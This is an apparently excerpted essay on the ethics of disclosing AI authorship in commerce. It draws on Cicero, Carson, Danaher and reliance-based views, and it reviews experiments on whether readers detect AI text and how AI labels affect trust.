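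These figures don't yet make the label meaningless, however. In information theory, if a share *p* of products carries a yes-or-no label, the label provides an average of −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits of information. At 1.7% that is about 0.12 bits, because buyers could nearly always have guessed "no". It peaks at one bit at 50% and falls to about 0.29 at 95%. So Steam's label has become more informative in the past three years and is now about as informative as it can be. The formula measures only how hard the answer is to guess, not whether anyone cares about it. Sweeney would be right about a store where 95% of games carried the label. There, the useful notice would be one on the few games made without AI. A missing label can't serve as that notice because developers report on themselves, so, as GaugeDB warns, a game without a disclosure isn't necessarily free of AI.

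Sweeney has also attacked the label for nearly the opposite reason. *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"* (Koselke, 2026) reports his complaint that the label is a "Scarlet Letter of AI" that makes it "much, much, much harder" for a developer to succeed. A label that buyers found meaningless wouldn't hurt sales. He could consistently answer that the label does harm now and will be meaningless later, but the present harm would still show that buyers care. PC Gamer's writer suspected that AI enthusiasts want labels gone because many players dislike AI content and can't avoid it if nobody tells them.

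Workman's own complaint was that Steam's label covered too much. GamesRadar+'s *Valve artist says that's "like saying food products shouldn't have their ingredients list"* reports that he thought it applied to any developer who used Gmail, Slack or Adobe's software. Valve has since narrowed its disclosure form. According to GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact*, the form now excludes tools that merely make developers more efficient and covers content that players consume, including translation. That fixes the problem Workman raised. It also weakens Sweeney's argument, since AI may be involved in nearly every shop's website while people still write many of the descriptions.

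Ayi Sánchez, an artist who has worked on Valve's game *Counter-Strike*, made the comparison with food ingredients in the GamesRadar+ headline. He said buyers should have the information to decide, and that only those who know their product is "low effort" fear giving it. Workman replied that food can damage your health and a game can't. But people also read ingredients for other reasons, as when a vegetarian checks for gelatine. A better answer, for a rucksack, is that an ingredients list covers the food and not who designed the packet. The rucksack's description is packaging, whereas the AI-generated voices and pictures in a game are part of what the player has paid for.

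Widespread use of AI in customer chats would make a notice unnecessary only if customers could assume they were always talking to an AI. They can't, because some shops still employ people to answer.

### What a seller must volunteer

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what an honest seller may leave unsaid. In the third book of *De Officiis*, his treatise on duties from 44 BC, Cicero describes an honest merchant who brings a full cargo of grain from Alexandria to Rhodes during a famine, when grain prices there are very high. On the way, the merchant passed several other ships carrying grain to the same harbour. Cicero asks whether he may keep quiet about them and sell at the highest price he can get.

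An ancient case about a grain seller resembles that of accurate content published without disclosure. The seller's grain is sound, his measures are fair and he tells no lies, but he leaves out a fact about the circumstances of the sale.

Cicero presents the debate through two Stoic philosophers, Diogenes of Babylon and his pupil Antipater. Diogenes holds that a seller must declare defects as far as the law requires and must not misrepresent anything, but may otherwise get the best price he can. He distinguishes concealing something from not revealing it, and points out that he isn't revealing the nature of the gods to his listeners either, though knowing that would do them more good than knowing the price of wheat. Antipater holds that the buyer should know every detail the seller knows, because nature has made people members of one community and each should treat the common interest as his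 own. Diogenes replies that if fellowship goes that far, nobody should sell anything and everyone should give their goods away.

Antipater and Diogenes disagree again about the sale of a house that its owner knows to be unhealthy, infested and close to collapse. Antipater argues that letting a buyer rush into the purchase is worse than refusing to show a lost traveller the way, because it deliberately leads the buyer astray. Diogenes answers that nobody forced the buyer to buy, and that it would be absurd for an auctioneer to shout, "Here is an unsanitary house for sale".

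Cicero decides against both sellers. He agrees with Diogenes that merely keeping quiet isn't concealment, but says a seller does conceal if, for his own profit, he tries to keep others from finding out something he knows that is in their interest to know. He supports this with a Roman judgment. The augurs, priests who watched the sky for omens, had ordered Claudius to pull down the parts of his house that blocked their view. Claudius sold the house without mentioning the order, and the judge made him pay for the buyer's loss. That precedent fits the rotten house better than the grain, which had no defect, so the case against the grain merchant depends on Cicero's definition alone.

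Diogenes would require the rucksack shop to disclose only what the law demands. Antipater would have it disclose the AI, but also the factory's wages, the wholesale price and the cheaper shop across the road, a standard sellers don't follow in practice. Cicero's test is more useful because it has two separate conditions, the seller's profit motive and the buyer's interest in knowing. An owner who never thought of mentioning the AI is just keeping quiet, but one who drafts a notice and deletes it after reading that such notices lose sales is silent for profit, like the merchant. The comparison with the merchant fails on the customer's interest. A Rhodian who knew about the ships could have waited a few days and bought grain for less, whereas a customer who knew that an AI wrote an accurate page would face the same bag at the same price. If she objects to machines replacing translators, she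 would want to know, but Cicero's examples all concern buyers who lose money or risk their safety, so they don't settle whether a conviction counts as an interest. In the chat she may well gain by knowing, since she could ask for an employee with the authority to accept a late return.

The modern philosopher Thomas Carson stands nearer to Diogenes. Carson (2001), in *Deception and Withholding Information in Sales*, gives salespeople four duties, each of them "prima facie", meaning that it binds unless a weightier duty overrides it:

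- warn customers of potential hazards;
- refrain from lying and deception;
- answer questions about the goods fully and honestly;
- refrain from steering customers towards purchases that the salesperson has reason to think will harm them.

Carson's first duty, to warn buyers about hazards, is the only one that requires sellers to volunteer information, and he keeps it narrow. Someone selling tobacco needn't mention the risks, because almost everyone knows them. Someone selling a car with anti-lock brakes must explain that pumping them in an emergency, as drivers learned to do with older brakes, can lengthen the stopping distance. Accurate weights and volumes present no hazard, so the shop has no duty to volunteer anything on its product pages. *Information Disclosure in Sales* (Holley, 1998) goes further and requires sellers to disclose whatever a buyer would need to judge reasonably whether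 to buy. Even under that stricter rule, the shop would have to disclose the capacity, the weight and the rain cover, but not who wrote the page.

Lee's teaching note *Carson: Duties of Salespeople* words the last duty more broadly, to include purchases customers will regret. A customer who boycotts firms that use AI might well regret the rucksack. But the shop would breach this duty only if it knew that about her and pushed her to buy the rucksack anyway, and it does neither by showing every customer the same page.

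The duty not to deceive poses a problem for the chat. In *Lying and Deception* (2010), Carson accepts that withholding information can be deceptive when there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide it. His example is a tax adviser who doesn't mention an exemption that would save her client a lot of money. Nobody expects a byline on a product page, but a customer might expect a shop to tell her she is talking to a chatbot. Laws requiring chatbots to identify themselves would strengthen that expectation, because people who know the rule will assume they are talking to a person unless told otherwise. In his review of the book, James Edwin Mahon doubts that an expectation is enough, because deceiving someone requires intent, and a person can disappoint an expectation without intending anyone to believe something false. On Mahon's view, an owner who switched on the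 chatbot without thinking about whether customers would take it for a person hasn't deceived them. If she called it Jane and gave it a photograph, she probably intended them to believe it was a person.

Carson defends his duties with a version of the golden rule, which says that if I think someone may do something to another person, I can't consistently object when somebody does it to me in relevantly similar circumstances. The owner probably wouldn't care if an AI had written the catalogue she orders her rucksacks from, so long as the weights were right. But if she spent half an hour in the manufacturer's chat explaining to "Jane" why a late payment was not her fault, she might be annoyed to find out the next day that Jane was an AI. If so, she can't consistently say that her own customers have no reason to object to the same treatment.

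Carson's rules also leave some room for declining to answer. He says that a salesperson who can't or won't answer a question completely should make that clear and not pretend to have answered it. So a seller may politely refuse to tell a customer who emails to ask whether an AI wrote the description, as long as the refusal doesn't come across as a no. Refusing in the chat would be honest too, but a customer who asks whether she's talking to a person can more or less infer from a refusal that she isn't.

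## The view that it depends on what the audience relies on

On an intermediate view, a publisher should disclose AI authorship when, and only when, its silence would give the audience a false belief about something they reasonably rely on. People who favour disclosure struggle to explain what a shopper gains by learning whether a person or an AI wrote "holds 40 litres", while their opponents have difficulty with the case of a customer who explains herself at length to an AI she believes is a human employee.

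The audience must both hold a false belief about the source and rely on it. A shopper may vaguely assume that a human copywriter wrote what she is reading, but she isn't relying on that belief if she would do nothing differently without it. Another customer may badly need a person with authority over returns, but if the chat window is headed "automated returns help", she has no false belief about what is answering her.

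### Meeting notes and a eulogy

Sahebi and Montefiore, researchers at Macquarie University, defend a version of this view with two examples. In one, you use ChatGPT to tidy up your notes from a meeting, a colleague remarks on how clear they are, and you don't mention the AI. In the other, at your mother's funeral, her best friend gives a heartfelt eulogy, and you find out later that an AI wrote all of it. They hold that staying silent about the AI is deceptive in both cases, but much harder to excuse in the case of the eulogy.

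Their analysis borrows from the philosopher John Danaher, who was writing about robots. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, holds that a robot deceives when it uses a signal, such as a statement or a human-like gesture, in a way that violates the expectations people attach to that signal, and when this serves some ulterior end of the robot or of someone behind it. He sorts such deceptions by what they mislead people about:

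- external state deception concerns the world outside the robot, as when a diagnostic robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment;
- superficial state deception suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks, such as affection;
- hidden state deception conceals a capacity that the robot has, as when it turns its eyes away but keeps filming with a hidden camera.

Sahebi and Montefiore apply these categories to people who use AI. After reading your notes, your colleague believes that you can write clearly, which may well be true, and that you wrote the notes yourself, which is false. What you did after the meeting is an event in the world, so they class this as external state deception. Likewise, the friend who gave the eulogy may have wished your mother well, but you falsely believe the speech came from those feelings. In both examples, people can reach a true conclusion from evidence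 that isn't what it seems, so the argument still applies when the content is accurate.

They call the silence about the notes objectionable but permissible, because the false belief is trivial and nobody has to disclose everything about how they work. Whether a false belief is trivial depends on the setting and its social norms, as their spelling bee example illustrates. The friend's silence might be permissible too, even though the false belief it creates isn't trivial. If grief had left her unable to write anything in time, and she endorsed the AI's words as her own, her circumstances could outweigh the wrong. A shop could therefore defend its silence by showing either that the false belief is trivial or that something else outweighs the wrong, as the owner from Izmir might by citing her halting English.

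The argument depends mostly on Sahebi and Montefiore's claim that depriving people of such information is wrong if they deserve to have it. Someone who thinks shoppers deserve only a correct weight and a working refund could accept the rest of the argument and still conclude that the shop owes them no disclosure. So the argument needs an account of what people are entitled to expect in each setting.

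Danaher borrows a distinction from the philosopher Avishai Margalit between thick relations, such as family and friendship, which carry duties of loyalty, and thin ones, whose standard example is a market exchange. Hidden state deception by a robot companion can amount to betrayal, but Danaher counts our relation with a coffee-making robot as thin. A customer's relation with a shop's returns chat is surely thin too. This helps explain why not disclosing AI authorship matters more at a funeral than in a shop. Thin relations still have basic moral rules, though, and a shop can break them by misleading a customer about something she acts on.

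Danaher also doubts that superficial state deception is usually deception at all. He argues that behaviour is the best evidence we have of anyone's feelings, so if a robot consistently behaves as though it cares, people may treat the care as genuine. He requires the behaviour to be complete and consistent, so a chatbot that writes "I'm so sorry, I'll do everything I can" and then only repeats the 30-day rule fails his test, whether or not it has feelings.

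### What people rely on besides truth

TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues that readers care mainly about the mind behind the words. A person who asserts something stakes some reputation on it and can answer follow-up questions, but nobody does this for AI text. A commenter on the essay imagines two posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that anyone can verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers. The other is a collection of Vietnam veterans' first-hand accounts of human rights abuses. If both turned out to be AI output, only the number would keep its value.

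The second post needs adjusting here, because accounts that an AI invented would be false. If a researcher had really interviewed the veterans and an AI had written up the recordings, most of the value would survive, and readers would chiefly want to know that somebody had checked the write-up. The rucksack's weight is like the number, since the customer can put the bag on a scale. Other accurate content may leave an audience relying on one or more of these:

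- attention, meaning that a person has read what they wrote or thought about their situation;
- expertise, meaning that someone competent made the judgements or checked them;
- sincerity, meaning that the feelings in a message belong to whoever sent it;
- power to act, meaning that whoever is answering can change the outcome.

Readers can rely on the capacity, weight and rain cover listed on the bag's English page without assuming that anyone has used the bag. But suppose the AI adds that the hip belt "takes the load off your shoulders on a long walk". Even if that is true, a reader will reasonably assume that somebody has walked a long way with the bag, when the AI was only working from a specification sheet. The owner could cut the sentence or try the bag on a long walk.

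On the German page, the customer relies on the translation matching the original, which it does. Readers of other translations may rely on more than accuracy. Suppose an AI translates the leaflet in a box of tablets and gets every dose right. The patient can't check the doses herself. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, points out that patients sign consent forms they barely understand because they trust the training, certification and oversight behind them, and people probably trust medicine leaflets for similar reasons. If a qualified person checked the translation, that trust is well placed and the AI's role is a process fact. If nobody did, the patient is relying on a review that never took place, even though the leaflet happens to be right. The company owes her that review. Labeling the leaflet "translated by AI" instead would leave her to decide alone whether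 to take the tablets.

The reader of a translated novel relies on a different kind of expertise. There is no single correct way to translate a pun or a shift in tone, so the reader assumes a translator made each choice based on some view of the book. An AI translation could contain no errors and still mislead the reader about how those choices were made. The publisher should disclose it, though the case for disclosure is weaker for translated instructions in a cookery book.

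In the chat, a customer who only wants to know who pays the postage relies on the answer being true and on the shop honouring it. If she is pleading for an exception because her parcel came late, she relies on someone's attention and on their power to grant one. The shop can't tell in advance which conversation it will get, and a question about postage can turn into a plea about a late parcel, so it makes sense to put a notice at the start of every chat.

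Now suppose the bag arrived after her brother's birthday and she complains angrily. PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* quotes Molnar, one of the researchers whose work it covers, saying that people don't want AI-generated apologies, however polished, because they sound hollow and may even signal disrespect. Molnar was talking about everyday personal messages, and a shop's apology serves a different purpose. If the shop writes "We're sorry your order was late and have refunded the postage", the customer relies mostly on the refund. A warm letter signed by the owner invites her to rely on its sincerity. If the owner never saw the complaint, "I'm so sorry" is untrue. The case is harder if the owner read it, regrets the delay, and let an AI choose every word. As with the eulogy, the feeling is real but the careful wording isn't evidence of it. That is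 probably trivial between a shop and a customer who has her refund.

### Reliance and mere preference

One objection is that any preference can pass for reliance, since a shopper who dislikes AI need only say that she was relying on a human copywriter. A test in *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing generative AI systems, helps answer this. It treats a chatbot's misrepresentation as material when correcting it would "plausibly and non-trivially change" the user's understanding, reliance or decision in the task at hand. If we apply that test to the shop, a shopper who learns that an AI wrote the page has still found the 40-litre bag she needs, but the customer pleading about the late parcel will probably ask for an employee once she learns that she is talking to an AI.

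A shopper who boycotts firms that use AI would also change her decision if she learned that AI wrote the product page. The restriction to the task at hand excludes her only if her task is just to find a good bag, and she might reply that it includes spending her money at firms she approves of. A better answer is that reliance is reasonable only if she has grounds for it. An unsigned page gives her no particular reason to think a person wrote it, so she is guessing. If the shop says it does everything by hand, or misleads her when she asks, she has grounds and the shop is at fault.

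This puts the burden of asking on people with unusual convictions, which is a real drawback. The burden would shift if most shoppers assumed a human author and chose shops on that basis, so the answer depends partly on what people actually expect. Silence can also give readers grounds for a belief about who wrote a page. *Lying and Omissions* (2018) notes that not speaking can count as communication in some contexts. If a shop labels most of its AI-written pages and leaves one unlabelled, readers will assume a person wrote that page.

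The shop doesn't have to intend any of this. Mahon wouldn't call an unintended false impression deception, but Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, start from the person deceived, as Tarsney does, and count even unintended deception as wrong when it harms people or society. Their approach is more useful for deciding whether to put up a notice, because a customer wastes the same half hour on a chatbot that can't help her whether the owner meant to mislead her or not. The owner's intentions affect how much blame she deserves for the past, but once the owner knows that customers are mistaken, she has the same reason to correct them either way.

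### Whether anyone could follow it

This view may be too vague to apply. Even in academic publishing, where authors have editors and written policies, The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Ghost in the Machine* (2026) calls the distinction that decides whether disclosure is necessary "notoriously fuzzy". The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) describes researchers, publishers and institutions struggling with inconsistent norms. A shopkeeper with 3,000 listings can't work out what each reader of each page relies on. She would also be judging her own case, and she has a commercial reason to conclude that she needn't disclose.

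The usual remedy is to make rules for kinds of use. *The Ghost in the Machine* proposes that authors generally needn't disclose proofreading or rephrasing but must fully disclose AI-generated sections and drafts. *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2025) similarly sorts uses by whether disclosure should be mandatory, optional or unnecessary. A scale based on how much the AI wrote would serve the shop badly, because it would put notices on thousands of lists of weights and pockets, which nobody reads for their authorship. Rules based on reliance could be just as short. Every chat would carry a notice, while figures would need none. A claim about how the bag feels would come from someone who has used it, and a letter signed by a named person would come from a person who has read the complaint. These rules will sometimes misfire,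 as when a customer with a ten-second question has to read a line about AI, but that does little harm. Traffic law similarly combines a vague duty to drive carefully with a speed limit that nobody has to interpret.

Considering what the audience relies on also helps with wording a disclosure. Nissenbaum describes a "transparency paradox" in online privacy policies, where people don't read a notice that covers every detail, but a short one leaves out the details that matter. A shop can avoid this problem by stating the one fact its customers would act on. For example, "This is an AI. It can't accept late returns, but our staff can" is more useful than "AI-generated" and still short.

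### When expectations change

The most serious objection concerns norms. If triviality depends on what people expect, firms could abolish the duty to disclose by keeping quiet about AI until everyone assumes they use it. Such shifts do happen. *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, an article by researchers in Katie Couric Media, reports that employers already discount cover letters because so many applicants use AI, and rely more on personal recommendations. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) described the norms for AI-enabled communication as "inchoate", which leaves early adopters a good deal of room to set them.

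Part of this result is harmless, as Walsh accepted when he allowed that society might one day drop his red flag law. Expectations may also be harder to shift than the objection assumes. American law has a similar circle, because the constitutional protection against searches depends on people's reasonable expectations of privacy, which presumably depend on the law. In *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, Kugler and Strahilevitz (2017) tested this after the Supreme Court's *Riley* decision strengthened the privacy of mobile phones. They found that expectations rose slightly, only among the 40% of their sample who had heard of the ruling, and that the rise had vanished a year later. Jacobi and Jaeger, in *Katz's Imperfect Circle*, likewise found little evidence that court decisions commonly shape what people expect. They warn that judges tend to mistake their own expectations for society's,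 and a shop owner who uses AI all day could easily make the same mistake about her customers.

These studies are only modestly reassuring, because most people never heard of the ruling but encounter chatbots all the time. Daily experience could change expectations much faster than a court can.

Nissenbaum offers a stronger reply with her theory of contextual integrity (CI). She complains that the flow of personal information online follows technical possibility, "whatever the Net allows", and wants norms that answer to the purposes and values of each social setting. Patients expect doctors not to sell their records to marketers, and on her approach that norm doesn't lapse just because selling records has become easy. Similarly, a returns desk exists to sort out problems after a sale, so a customer needs to know whether whoever is answering can sort hers out, however common chatbots become.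 *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive…* objects that the theory can judge a disruptive technology only in retrospect, and may legitimise it in the meantime. That is a fair worry about AI companions, which have no long-settled purpose to appeal to, but less of a worry for returns desks, which are much older than chatbots.

The view as stated has a gap while expectations are changing. A customer who has met both people and AIs in chat windows may be unsure which she has reached. The shop's silence then gives her no false belief, so the view doesn't require the shop to tell her, even though this is when a notice would help her most. A defender of the reliance view can widen the condition, so that a publisher owes disclosure when silence leaves people either mistaken or unsure about something they reasonably rely on. This doesn't require reopening the dispute over whether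 keeping someone ignorant is deception. The wider version still exempts the list of weights and pockets, because nobody relies on its authorship, and it keeps the notice on the chat until customers no longer have to wonder.

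## What readers infer from a label and from its absence

When a shop doesn't mention that AI wrote its text, most customers can't tell. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-made text, images or voices from human ones. Voices were the easiest. Of 24 results on text, only two were clearly better than guessing. Ramos counted each rater as a single observation, so very small studies could hardly meet that standard. Two assessors of applications to a physiotherapy course didn't meet it, even though they caught 97% and 99% of the AI-written statements.

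Some of these studies come close to the shop's three cases. In one, 151 online consumers correctly distinguished genuine restaurant reviews from AI-generated fakes 53% of the time. In another, 20 university language instructors had a 28% chance of recognising a machine translation from English into Arabic, so they mostly took it for a human translator's work. In a third, 21 women held written conversations with a person or an AI. Those who had not been warned that their partner might be a chatbot identified the partner correctly 52% of the time, compared with 85% for those who had. These are small studies, the last one especially, but the gap makes sense, because people who suspect a chatbot can test it with an odd question, which they can't do with a web page.

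News readers are no better at telling machine text from human text. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, had 1,054 people rate short news texts on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The average ratings for human journalists and for each of six AI models all fell near the middle, although only about 2% of the texts came from people. The models were old, and some were small enough to run on a laptop. Participants improved over their first 15 to 20 texts, but after about 30 they got worse and called more texts fake. A customer who is good at spotting machine text may likewise get worse at it while comparing rucksacks.

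According to research summarised in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026), people who use language models every day for their own writing identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy, while training raises other people's score only to about 55%. The shop's silence therefore hides its use of AI from most of its customers, but not all.

### What people assume when nobody tells them

Experiments suggest that when readers can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a text, most treat it as a person's. They are misled if an AI wrote it, which they could avoid by keeping an open mind.

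In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two AI models rewrite each of six real posts from before 2020 under four different instructions. Each of 214 participants saw one original and three rewritten posts. They rated how trustworthy and open each post seemed before hearing anything about AI, then judged whether a person had written it unaided. They were right 49% of the time. This slightly understates their ability, because three-quarters of the posts were AI-altered and people leaned towards "human". They called 43% of the AI-altered posts AI, and 22% of the originals. With equal numbers of each, they would have scored about 55%.

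Readers' tendency to guess "human" matters more than their accuracy. They judged the AI-altered posts to be human 275 times and AI 276 times, and the originals human 144 times and AI 48 times. When Joos and colleagues compared the trust ratings readers had given earlier, they found practically no difference between altered and original posts (0.016 points on a five-point scale). The AI only revised existing drafts, which falls short of AI authorship. But one instruction told it to add an idea that the original post didn't contain, and readers rated those posts as more trustworthy than the ones it had only been asked to refine. Readers had no way of knowing which ideas came from the author.

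Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested the default more directly. They asked 647 Americans to imagine an email in which Alex thanked a friend, applied for a job or commented on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written every email. They told one group that Alex had used AI for the whole message, a second that Alex had written every word, and a third that it could be either. They told the fourth group nothing about AI at this stage. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and skill, and Zhu and Molnar combined the ratings into a score that averaged about zero.

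The group that knew about the AI gave Alex −0.94, and the group that thought Alex had written every word gave 0.39. The group that heard nothing gave 0.43, which is statistically the same as 0.39. The group that heard it could be either gave 0.13. If that last score is a weighted average of the two certain ones, the weight shows how likely people thought it was that Alex had used AI:

*p* = (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.2

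People who were thinking about AI put the chance that it had been used at about one in five, and people who weren't reacted as though there was no chance. Zhu and Molnar find this striking because 46% of the same participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. The comparison is a little unfair, since someone who used AI for one message in that time may have written fifty others without it. Even so, zero is too low an estimate for a random email, while one in five could be sensible.

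Whether silence misleads depends on what the fourth group was thinking. They may have believed that Alex wrote the email, or they may never have considered the question. On Mahon's distinction, the first would be a mistake and the second mere ignorance. The lower score in the "could be either" group points to the second, because raising the possibility was enough to change people's view of Alex. But their ignorance still mattered, because they drew conclusions about Alex's sincerity from sentences Alex hadn't written. Someone who has never wondered who wrote the rucksack page draws no such conclusions, because she isn't judging the copywriter.

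The best evidence of what readers assume about unlabelled published text comes from headlines. Altay and Gilardi found that human-written headlines were rated lower when labelled as AI-generated than when unlabelled. The drop was about as large as the one an earlier experiment had found between headlines labelled "AI" and headlines labelled "human", so they infer that readers take an unlabelled headline to be human. Quality may strengthen this assumption, at least for art. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that people tend to credit the works they like to human artists, whatever the real source. If the same is true of prose, the better the AI's description, the more likely a customer is to imagine that a person wrote it.

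This default seems to have persisted since Zhu and Molnar collected their answers in November 2024, though Walsh expected it to fade eventually. The LinkedIn readers, who judged posts rewritten by a 2026 model, still leaned towards "human", even after the researchers had asked them about authorship.

### Suspicion without a label

Some readers suspect AI without being prompted, and some say so in Amazon book reviews. Dibia collected 863 critical reviews, of one to three stars, of 78 bestsellers in eight categories, and used a language model to find those that accused the book of being AI-written. There were 38, or 4.4%. The share was 35% for books about generative AI, under 6% in every other category, and under 1% for American history. These figures measure complaints rather than beliefs, because people who suspected AI but didn't mind would have had no reason to write a critical review.

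Many of the complaints were weak. Seven of the 36 that Dibia could classify gave no evidence, and the most common grounds were a ChatGPT-like style and shallow content. A few reviewers had better reasons, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or a colouring book with leaves growing out of a character's head. Two reviewers said that books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, were AI-generated. They seem to have meant that the books were bland.

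Readers rely on poor clues in experiments too. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) lists wordiness and grammatical errors among the false signs people use. Joos and colleagues also found that readers flagged posts from an AI told not to sound like AI more often than posts it had simply refined. If a shop says nothing about authorship, most customers will therefore assume a person wrote the page, and a few will suspect AI for reasons that have little to do with who wrote it. Customers might accuse an owner of using AI because the descriptions she wrote herself are dull.

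### When people expect to be told

Even if silence leaves people with a false impression, they may not mind. Fang, Wen and Lee tested when people think disclosure is necessary by giving each of 727 Americans one short scenario and asking for a yes or a no. The participant was a reader in half of the scenarios and the writer in the other half. The text was meant to evaluate the writer (a cover letter, for example), to teach or to entertain. Each of four measures of AI use, including replaceability and directness, was either high or low.

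Readers' odds of answering yes were about 2.6 times as high when the AI's words went into the text almost unaltered. The odds fell by about half when the writer could have produced something comparable without AI, and by about 70% when the writer had steered the AI firmly towards a plan. The writer's effort made no detectable difference, which is surprising because laziness is one of the most common complaints about people who use AI.

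These results suggest that the shop's German page most needs a notice, since the shop couldn't have produced it without AI and used the output unedited. That's awkward for the reliance view, which holds that a translation that matches the original needs no disclosure. A defender of that view would also expect people to care more when they rely on the writer's own ability, but the purpose of the text had no significant effect. However, the estimate was uncertain enough that the odds of a yes could be twice as high for a tutorial as for a cover letter, and none of the scenarios involved buying anything.

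Fang and colleagues also found that when the AI took the lead, writers' odds of calling disclosure necessary were 80% lower than readers'. When writers steered the AI firmly, a second term in the model almost exactly cancels the first (−1.59 + 1.55 on the log-odds scale), so readers and writers agree. The disagreement is about text that the writer left largely to the AI, such as an overnight batch. Because participants were randomly assigned to read or write, the gap comes from the role and not from differences between the people. As a group, participants wanted others to give a notice that they wouldn't have given themselves, which is the inconsistency that Carson's golden rule forbids.

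Support for disclosure is stronger in surveys that ask people what they want. Fang and colleagues cite one by Trusting News, a project that helps journalists earn trust, in which 93.8% of more than 6,000 respondents wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. In another survey, on advertising, 60% thought disclosure necessary when a brand uses AI to write product descriptions and taglines. The advertising survey is the closest to the case of the rucksack page.

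Respondents give up nothing by saying yes to such a question, and they were thinking about AI because they had just been asked about it. Zhu and Molnar's fourth group suggests that people rarely think about it otherwise. Still, a customer can want to know something she had never thought about before, and these surveys are evidence that most people would, though they don't show why. A large majority of Altay and Gilardi's participants favoured labelling AI content, and 62% also expected such labels to make headlines seem less true to them, so many people want the label as a warning about accuracy.

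### The replicant effect

The effect of a label also depends on what surrounds it. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, showed this with Airbnb host profiles, all written by real hosts. In the first experiment, they told one group that the hosts had written all the profiles and another that an AI system had generated all of them. Both groups gave the hosts the same average trust rating, 66.64 out of 100.

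In the second experiment, participants heard that AI had written some profiles and hosts had written others. This time, the more strongly a participant suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted its host. Jakesch and colleagues called this the replicant effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. Participants trusted a host less for seeming to have used AI when others hadn't, but they didn't mind AI-written profiles as such.

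A third experiment ruled out some simpler explanations. It used 15 profiles that people tended to think sounded like AI and 15 that sounded human. Participants who believed that hosts had written every profile trusted the AI-sounding ones slightly more (71.1 against 69.3). Participants who expected a mixture trusted the AI-sounding ones less, whether those profiles were labelled, no profiles were labelled, or participants had to guess the source first. Uncertainty about who wrote a profile can't be the whole cause, because trust fell even when a label removed that uncertainty. The most likely explanation is that people use authorship to judge hosts only when it differs between them.

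Researchers have since found the replicant effect in chats, online dating and email, according to *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*. The effect gives some support to Sweeney's view that a label loses its purpose once everything carries it. If the effect holds outside the laboratory, labelling everything would also shrink the trust penalty, meaning the fall in trust when people hear that AI made the same content. But the label lowers trust when only some content carries it, as in online shops today.

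People complained that an AI-written profile lacked emotion or authenticity, or that a host too lazy to write one might be lazy about other things, but rarely that the profile might be inaccurate. Their complaints were judgements about a person in whose home the reader may sleep, and few of them apply to a shop's list of weights and pockets. A customer might still wonder whether a shop that automates its descriptions also neglects its returns.

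### Whether the label helps readers judge what is true

A label helps people judge accuracy only if it lowers their belief in false claims more than their belief in true ones. Otherwise it only makes them more doubtful. Altay and Gilardi's experiments test this directly. In the first, 1,976 Americans each saw 16 headlines, half of them true. Journalists and other people wrote half of the headlines, and ChatGPT wrote the rest from the same articles. Some participants rated how accurate each headline was on a six-point scale, and the others rated how willing they would be to share it.

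Without labels, participants could tell true from false fairly well, rating true headlines 1.3 points higher. They also rated the AI's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the human ones. Adding an AI label lowered ratings by 0.21 points, nearly all of that advantage. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, so the label didn't help people tell them apart. It was also about the same for human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled as AI-written.

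Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, showed why. Some participants read an explanation of what "AI-generated" meant. When it said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, ratings fell by about as much as they did with an unexplained label. The label had no significant effect when the explanation said that a journalist had chosen the topic and AI had only drafted the article from the journalist's sources, or that AI had only polished the style. Readers who see an unexplained label evidently assume that AI did all the work. The English rucksack page falls between these cases, since the owner chose the product and supplied the sheet but AI wrote the final text. A label that said so might do the shop little harm.

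Other experiments found similar effects, with some variation. Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues (2022) reported from two experiments with 4,034 Americans that people who thought AI had written a headline were more likely to disbelieve it, whether it was true or false. Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels on AI-generated images modestly lowered belief in the claims the images implied, by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. But Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which the label made no difference. Messages about public policy moved people's opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert, and most participants believed the label. Perhaps readers weighing an argument need to know less about its source than readers who must take a headline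 on trust. If so, a customer reading that the bag weighs 1.3 kilograms is more like the headline reader, because the page gives her a fact without an argument for it.

Detail can make a notice more useful. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises research in which news disclosures that covered human oversight and accountability as well as AI use led readers to check sources more often. It isn't clear that a bare label has this effect. The detailed disclosures also lowered trust.

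### What an unlabelled page seems to promise

Once some pages carry a label, customers may draw conclusions from its absence on others. Fact-checking researchers call this the implied truth effect. When warnings appear on some false stories, people find the remaining stories more believable. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

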